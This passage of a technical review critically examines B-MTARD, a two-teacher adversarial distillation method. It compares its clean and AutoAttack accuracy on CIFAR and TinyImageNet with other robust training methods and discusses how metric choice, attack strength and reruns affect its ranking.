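For every method, Zhao and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest weighted robust accuracy. They mention no validation set, so they probably chose checkpoints using the test images, which would make all the results slightly too high. They also rank the methods by weighted robust accuracy. A method designed for robustness may have had a more robust checkpoint at another point in training, which they would not have reported. *MMARD* (2025), a later paper on adversarial distillation, selects checkpoints by accuracy under PGD.

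B-MTARD's settings have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues chose β and the starting temperature by comparing trained students, and again did not mention holding out separate images for the comparison. For MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-10, they started the temperatures at 2 instead of 1 and gave no reason.

### Clean accuracy against AutoAttack accuracy

These are the results for the ResNet-18 students (PreActResNet-18 on TinyImageNet):

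| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | TinyImageNet clean | TinyImageNet AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.57% | 0% | 75.18% | 0% | 65.03% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 84.20% | 43.49% | 56.16% | 19.76% | 50.08% | 18.54% |
| TRADES | 83.00% | 49.03% | 57.75% | 23.26% | 48.45% | 16.66% |
| ARD | 84.11% | 48.20% | 60.11% | 25.71% | 53.22% | 19.91% |
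| RSLAD | 83.99% | 50.98% | 58.25% | 26.50% | 48.78% | 17.11% |
| MTARD | 87.36% | 46.18% | 64.30% | 21.31% | 52.98% | 16.84% |
| B-MTARD | 88.20% | 47.44% | 65.08% | 23.98% | 56.81% | 17.71% |

On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD beats plain adversarial training by about 4 points in both clean and robust accuracy, and it also improves on MTARD. Compared with RSLAD, it gains 4.2 points of clean accuracy but loses 3.5 points under AutoAttack. TRADES and ARD are also more robust than B-MTARD.

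The pattern on CIFAR-100 is similar. B-MTARD improves on plain adversarial training and TRADES, but compared with RSLAD it gains 6.8 points of clean accuracy and loses 2.5 points under AutoAttack.

TinyImageNet is the only dataset where B-MTARD's ResNet beats RSLAD's on both clean accuracy (by 8.0 points) and robust accuracy (by 0.6). The robust margin is doubtful because RSLAD's accuracy there falls by 3.8 points between the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, while no other method in the comparison loses more than 2.5. If RSLAD had lost 2.5 points, its robust accuracy would be about 18.4%, higher than B-MTARD's. ARD is the stronger rival on this dataset, and against it B-MTARD gains 3.6 points of clean accuracy but loses 2.2 points of robust accuracy.

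Zhao and colleagues also compare B-MTARD with SCORE and with Fair-ARD and ABSLD, two distillation methods designed to make robustness more equal across classes. Excluding MTARD, B-MTARD is compared with seven other robust methods on each of six combinations of student and dataset. It has higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy in 14 of these 42 comparisons, and higher clean accuracy but lower AutoAttack accuracy in the other 28. One of the 14 is against a SCORE network that evidently failed to train properly, since its clean accuracy on TinyImageNet is 10.05%.

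None of the other methods beats B-MTARD on both clean and robust accuracy either. B-MTARD looks best in relative terms. On CIFAR-10, RSLAD has 10.6 points less clean accuracy than ordinary training of the same network. B-MTARD recovers 40% of that gap and loses 7% of RSLAD's robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it again recovers 40% of the gap, but loses just under 10% of the robust accuracy.

### Stronger attacks reduce the lead

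The comparison with RSLAD depends heavily on the attack. For the ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | RSLAD | B-MTARD | Difference | Difference in the average of clean and robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 60.41% | 61.42% | +1.01 | +2.61 |
| PGD, 20 steps of 0.003 | 55.73% | 54.40% | −1.33 | +1.44 |
| PGD, 20 steps of 2/255 | 53.94% | 51.68% | −2.26 | +0.97 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 30 steps | 52.67% | 49.88% | −2.79 | +0.71 |
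| AutoAttack | 50.98% | 47.44% | −3.54 | +0.33 |

Measured by FGSM alone, B-MTARD is a real improvement on every robust method in the comparison, but it compares less well with each stronger attack. Both two-teacher students lose about 7 points between the weaker PGD attack and AutoAttack, while adversarial training, TRADES, ARD and RSLAD each lose less than 5. The original MTARD paper by Zhao and colleagues has no AutoAttack results, so its figures made the method look better relative to other methods than it is.

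An attack stronger than AutoAttack would erase B-MTARD's remaining lead in the average if it cost B-MTARD 0.7 points more than RSLAD.

### How the choice of average decides the ranking

Zhao and colleagues rank methods by weighted robust accuracy, a measure they take from Gürel and colleagues (2021). If $a$ is clean accuracy, $r$ robust accuracy and $p$ the weight on attacked images, it is

$$A(p) = (1-p)\,a + p\,r.$$

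With $p$ set to 0.5 and AutoAttack as the attack, B-MTARD ranks first on CIFAR-10 with 67.82% and RSLAD second with 67.49%. Chance in the selection of the 10,000 test images could alone produce this 0.33-point gap, and training runs also vary. The separate differences in clean and robust accuracy, 4.2 and 3.5 points, are much too large to explain this way. The two students therefore do differ, but it is uncertain which has the higher average.

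The order reverses under the harmonic mean, which Takahashi and colleagues prefer, with B-MTARD at 61.7 and RSLAD at 63.4. B-MTARD drops from first to fifth among the nine robust methods in the CIFAR-10 comparison, behind RSLAD, ABSLD, SCORE and Fair-ARD.

The reason lies in how much each average values another point of robust accuracy. In the equal-weight mean it is always worth one point of clean accuracy. For the harmonic mean, the two derivatives are

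$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\,\frac{2ar}{a+r} = \frac{2r^2}{(a+r)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial r}\,\frac{2ar}{a+r} = \frac{2a^2}{(a+r)^2},$$

so a point of robust accuracy is worth $(a/r)^2$ points of clean accuracy. At RSLAD's values on CIFAR-10 that is 2.7 points, and on CIFAR-100 it is 4.8. The harmonic mean therefore puts more weight on robustness exactly where networks have least of it. That may be sensible, but it is a preference, and the exchange rate changes from dataset to dataset without the user choosing it.

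The equal-weight mean has a weakness too, because it can rank a network with no robustness above networks that have some. An ordinary network scores 47.29% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it scores 37.59%, almost the same as the adversarially trained network's 37.96%. Among the MobileNet-V2 students on TinyImageNet, the ordinary network resists none of the attacks, so its harmonic mean is zero, but its equal-weight mean of 31.05% is higher than those of TRADES (28.32%) and ARD (30.47%), which both resist some attacks.

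### The break-even share of attacked images

The weight $p$ can be read as the share of images reaching the classifier that are attacked, in which case $A(p)$ is the share of all images it classifies correctly. A user who can estimate $p$ can use that estimate instead of 0.5.

Suppose one student has $\Delta a$ points more clean accuracy than another and $\Delta r$ points less robust accuracy. The two get the same number of images right when $(1-p)\,\Delta a = p\,\Delta r$, which gives

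$$p^* = \frac{\Delta a}{\Delta a + \Delta r}.$$

For B-MTARD and RSLAD on CIFAR-10, this is 4.21/(4.21 + 3.54), or about 54%. B-MTARD gets more images right if attacks make up less than 54% of the total, and RSLAD does if they make up more. The table compares B-MTARD with the most robust rival for each student and dataset, using AutoAttack:

| Dataset and student | Most robust rival | Clean accuracy gained | Robust accuracy lost | Break-even share |
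|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | RSLAD | 4.21 | 3.54 | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | RSLAD | 5.89 | 5.65 | 51% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | RSLAD | 6.83 | 2.52 | 73% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 | RSLAD | 7.12 | 2.32 | 75% |
| TinyImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | ARD | 3.59 | 2.20 | 62% |
| TinyImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | ABSLD | 4.90 | 2.70 | 64% |

Every share is above one half, so B-MTARD has the higher equal-weight mean in all six rows, but its rival has the higher harmonic mean in each.

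An undefended network is the better choice when attacks are rare. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-18 has 6.37 points more clean accuracy than B-MTARD and 47.44 points less robust accuracy, so it classifies more images correctly when fewer than 12% are attacked. B-MTARD is therefore the best choice in this comparison when between 12% and 54% of images are attacked. On CIFAR-100, the range is 30% to 73%.

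Few services would expect a tenth of their images to be attacked, let alone half. A better reason to accept lower clean accuracy is that mistakes on attacked images do more harm. If such a mistake is $k$ times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even condition becomes $(1-p)\,\Delta a = k\,p\,\Delta r$. With 10% of images attacked, RSLAD is the better choice on CIFAR-10 once $k$ exceeds 10.7. The value of $k$ might be lower than that for a spam filter and higher for a face-recognition lock. These calculations assume that the share of attacked images is fixed, but real attackers may send more once they find that their attacks succeed.

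### Could one teacher reach the same point?

The simplest way to get more clean accuracy from a robust network is to put less weight on robustness. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with TRADES on a ResNet-18, lowering the coefficient to reach 88.2% clean accuracy would leave roughly 41% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. At the same clean accuracy, B-MTARD has 54.4% under a similar attack. Differences in training explain part of this gap, because the TRADES network in the B-MTARD paper is about 3 points more robust than the one Zhang and colleagues trained with a coefficient of 5. Most of the gap remains, so B-MTARD gives a much better trade-off than lowering the coefficient in TRADES.

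Adding a loss on clean images to distillation from a single robust teacher has also worked less well than using two teachers. Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 this way, and it matched B-MTARD's clean accuracy, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.7 points lower. They classify their robust teacher as ineffective, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

DGAD, which also uses a single robust teacher, did better. Park and Min's ResNet-18 beats MTARD on both measures. Its clean accuracy is 0.6 points lower than B-MTARD's, its AutoAttack accuracy is 3.2 points higher, and its equal-weight mean is 69.1%. Its robust teacher is 2.3 points more accurate on clean images than B-MTARD's, which may explain part of the difference. A clean teacher is therefore one way to reach about 88% clean accuracy with useful robustness, but probably not the only way and perhaps not the best.

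A more direct test would compare B-MTARD and RSLAD at the same clean accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tried seven B-MTARD settings with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and all had clean accuracy between 88.2% and 89.3%, while RSLAD had 84.0%. Putting more weight on the robust teacher might bring B-MTARD to 84%. Without that run, it is unclear whether B-MTARD would be more robust than RSLAD at that accuracy, or whether the two students lie on the same trade-off curve.

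### Black-box results and the limit of 100 queries

In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the network's weights. Zhao and colleagues used two kinds. One computes disturbances on another network and transfers them to the student, and the other queries the student repeatedly and uses its answers. B-MTARD's largest leads come from the second kind:

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean | PGD, transferred | Square Attack | RayS |
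|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.20% | 64.84% | 72.48% | 74.13% |
| ARD | 84.11% | 63.50% | 74.60% | 75.92% |
| RSLAD | 83.99% | 63.96% | 72.47% | 75.60% |
| B-MTARD | 88.20% | 65.29% | 79.82% | 80.98% |

Square Attack uses the class scores that the network returns, while RayS uses only the predicted class. Zhao and colleagues allowed each attack 100 queries per image, whereas AutoAttack gives Square Attack 5,000. Square Attack's random search can do little in 100 queries, and it lowers B-MTARD's clean accuracy by only 8.4 points, compared with 40.8 for AutoAttack. Accuracy under such a weak attack mostly reflects clean accuracy, where B-MTARD has its advantage.

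Clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole lead, since RSLAD loses 11.5 points to the same attack. The lead may be a real advantage for a service that blocks a user after 100 queries. But an attacker who made more queries, by waiting or by using several accounts, would succeed at a rate closer to the AutoAttack results.

The perturbations in the transferred attacks come from the robust teacher. Under these attacks, B-MTARD is 1.3 points ahead of RSLAD, compared with 4.2 points on clean images, so its accuracy drops more than RSLAD's. It is only half a point ahead of plain adversarial training under the same attacks.

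Zhao and colleagues also use the black-box results to argue that B-MTARD's robustness doesn't come from gradient masking. If it did, attacks without access to gradients might succeed where gradient attacks fail. Instead, a method that estimates gradients from queries was less effective than PGD on CIFAR-10, leaving 60.34% accuracy compared with 54.40%. Black-box attacks limited to 100 queries are usually weaker than PGD, so these results add little to the argument. The AutoAttack result is better evidence because the student still keeps 47.44% accuracy, even though AutoAttack's version of Square Attack uses many more queries.

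### Averaged logits and larger teachers

The two teachers can also be combined into a single target for the student, instead of each teaching on its own images. Zhao and colleagues did this by adapting a multi-teacher method from You and colleagues (2017). Their student learns from a weighted average of the two teachers' logits on both clean and attacked images.

In the earlier two-class example, averaging the teachers' probabilities gave 0.795. Averaging their logit gaps of 4.6 and 0.4 instead gives 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92. Averaging logits therefore gives the confident clean teacher more influence.

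The published results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are equal-weight means of clean and robust accuracy:

| Attack | Averaged logits | MTARD | B-MTARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.56% | 74.28% | 74.81% |
| PGD, 20 steps of 2/255 | 68.50% | 69.05% | 69.94% |
| PGD, 20 steps of 0.003 | 69.62% | 70.48% | 71.30% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 68.12% | 67.97% | 69.04% |
| AutoAttack | 67.09% | 66.77% | 67.82% |

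B-MTARD does better than averaged logits under every attack, by 0.7 points under AutoAttack. MTARD does worse than averaged logits under the two attacks that leave the lowest accuracy. Separate teachers with fixed equal weights, the control in the B-MTARD ablation, do no better than averaged logits overall: they are 0.3 points ahead under one PGD attack, 0.3 behind under the other and 0.75 behind under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Dividing the images between the teachers therefore seems to help little by itself, and most of B-MTARD's lead appears only after balancing. B-MTARD could still be worse on either clean or robust accuracy, because the paper reports only the means of the two for averaged logits.

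Better teachers did not help. Zhao and colleagues replaced the ResNet-56 clean teacher with a more accurate WideResNet-34-10, which has 95.83% clean accuracy. They then also replaced the robust teacher with a larger and more robust WideResNet-70-16:

| Clean teacher | Robust teacher | Mean, PGD with steps of 2/255 | Mean, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | WideResNet-34-10 | 69.94% | 69.04% |
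| WideResNet-34-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 69.09% | 68.48% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 68.49% | 67.89% |

Each replacement lowered the mean by between 0.5 and 0.9 points. This surprised Zhao and colleagues, who had presented MTARD in 2022 as able to fit teachers of any strength. The drop after the second replacement is consistent with Lee and Chung's later finding, from single teachers, that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. It doesn't confirm their explanation, because Zhao and colleagues didn't report clean and robust accuracy separately or test the students with AutoAttack. The drop after the first replacement needs a different explanation. B-MTARD adjusts for a teacher's average confidence, so the clean teacher's higher confidence alone should not have caused it.

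The result makes the method harder to use in practice. It is not always safe to choose the clean teacher with the highest accuracy and the robust teacher with the highest robustness, and there are many more pairs of teachers to try than single teachers.

### Results from other groups

Two later papers, *MMARD* and *CIARD* (by Lu and colleagues), list scores for these methods without retraining them. *MMARD* repeats MTARD's original CIFAR-100 scores, and the B-MTARD scores in *CIARD* match the original paper's. *MMARD* calls MTARD's gain in clean accuracy significant but treats its drop in robust accuracy as a reason not to use it where robustness is the goal. *CIARD*'s ablation is closer to an independent check, because it includes a two-teacher student without either of *CIARD*'s additions. That student comes within half a point of MTARD's clean and PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10, although it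 was trained with a different attack.

Takahashi and colleagues' 2026 paper appears to contain a real rerun. They don't say how they obtained the B-MTARD results, but the figures differ from the published ones. Their students are Pre-Activation ResNet-18 networks:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.40% | 47.76% | 56.21% | 25.48% |
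| RSLAD | 83.40% | 51.49% | 58.05% | 28.39% |
| B-MTARD | 89.52% | 45.12% | 65.25% | 23.06% |
| Joint Distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% | 59.45% | 28.79% |

Clean accuracy remains high. On CIFAR-10, it is 1.3 points above the original figure, while AutoAttack accuracy is 2.3 points below its original figure. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy is 0.2 points higher and AutoAttack accuracy is 0.9 points lower.

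B-MTARD is now less robust than the plain adversarially trained network, by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on CIFAR-100, so it no longer meets the criterion for a real improvement. The main reason is that the baseline is stronger. Takahashi and colleagues' adversarially trained network has about the same clean accuracy as the one in the B-MTARD paper, but is 4.3 points more robust on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 points more robust on CIFAR-100. At least part of B-MTARD's original advantage over adversarial training therefore came from a weak baseline.

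B-MTARD also loses its lead over RSLAD in the equal-weight mean on CIFAR-10, scoring 67.3% against RSLAD's 67.4%, and the break-even share falls from 54% to 49%. On CIFAR-100, its equal-weight mean is still 0.9 points higher than RSLAD's, but only 0.04 points higher than Joint Distillation's. Its harmonic mean is lower than even that of plain adversarial training on both datasets.

This is one rerun by a group with a competing method, and the teachers may not have been the same. Takahashi and colleagues use a WideResNet-34-10 as the clean teacher in their own CIFAR-10 experiments. If they also used it for B-MTARD, the weaker robustness could be due to the problem with larger teachers that Zhao and colleagues had reported.

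Takahashi and colleagues also tried the balancing rules with Double Distillation. Clean accuracy rose by about one point, from 84.08% to 85.12%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell by about one and a third points, from 51.69% to 50.37%. As printed, their temperature rule moves each teacher's entropy towards the student's, whereas B-MTARD's moves the two teachers' entropies towards each other. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the original rule would have done.

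### Combining two networks without distillation

The crudest way to combine a clean network and a robust network directly is to pick one at random for each image. Matching B-MTARD's clean accuracy of 88.20% on CIFAR-10 would require picking the ordinary ResNet-18 about 40% of the time and the RSLAD student about 60%. Against an attacker who knows which network will classify the image, robust accuracy would be 0.6 × 50.98, or about 31%. B-MTARD reaches 47.44%, a far better trade-off than choosing at random between these two networks.

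Mixing the outputs is a stronger alternative. Bai and colleagues developed two versions of it, adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS. In the simplest form, the final probabilities are

$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_C(x) + \alpha\,p_R(x),$$

where $p_C$ comes from the clean network, $p_R$ from the robust one, and α is the robust network's share. Take two classes and α = 0.7:

1. On an attacked image, the attack fools the clean network completely, and it gives the correct class a probability of 0.01. The robust network gives it 0.75. The mixture gives it 0.53, which is still correct.
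2. On a clean image that the robust network gets wrong, the robust network gives the correct class 0.45 and the clean network gives it 0.99. The mixture gives it 0.61, so the clean network has corrected the mistake.
3. On another attacked image, the robust network is right but gives the correct class only 0.65. The mixture gives it 0.46 and fails, although the robust network alone would have succeeded.

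In general, a fooled clean network cannot make the mixture wrong if the robust network's lead for the correct class is more than (1−α)/α, which is 0.43 here. Mixing therefore works well when the robust network has high confidence on the attacked images it gets right and low confidence on the clean images it gets wrong. B-MTARD does nearly the opposite, removing differences in confidence between the two teachers before the student learns from them.

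Compared with the single robust WideResNet-70-16 on RobustBench, MixedNUTS gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and loses 1.0 point of robust accuracy, so the two break even when 66% of inputs are attacked. By the strict test, MixedNUTS moves along the trade-off without improving it, as B-MTARD does compared with RSLAD. Its clean accuracy of 95.19% and robust accuracy of 69.71% aren't comparable with B-MTARD's, because the robust model in MixedNUTS is far larger than a ResNet-18 and was trained on millions of additional images.

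The methods also differ in how much computation they need to classify an image. B-MTARD uses both teachers during training but keeps only the student, which has about 11 million weights if it is a ResNet-18. MixedNUTS runs two networks on every image, and the WideResNet-70-16 alone has 267 million weights. Generalist, which Wang and Wang proposed in 2023, averages the weights of learners that specialise in different tasks. The result is a single network that takes no more computation to run than one of the learners, and the method needs no teacher.

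Mixing a clean network with a robust one doesn't have to make the model much larger. B-MTARD's clean teacher for CIFAR-10 is a ResNet-56, which usually has fewer than a million weights, so running it beside an RSLAD student would increase the number of weights by less than a tenth. Zhao and colleagues had both networks but did not try the combination. It would need careful testing with attacks on the two networks together, but comparing it with a student trained on two teachers would show directly whether training on two teachers is worthwhile.
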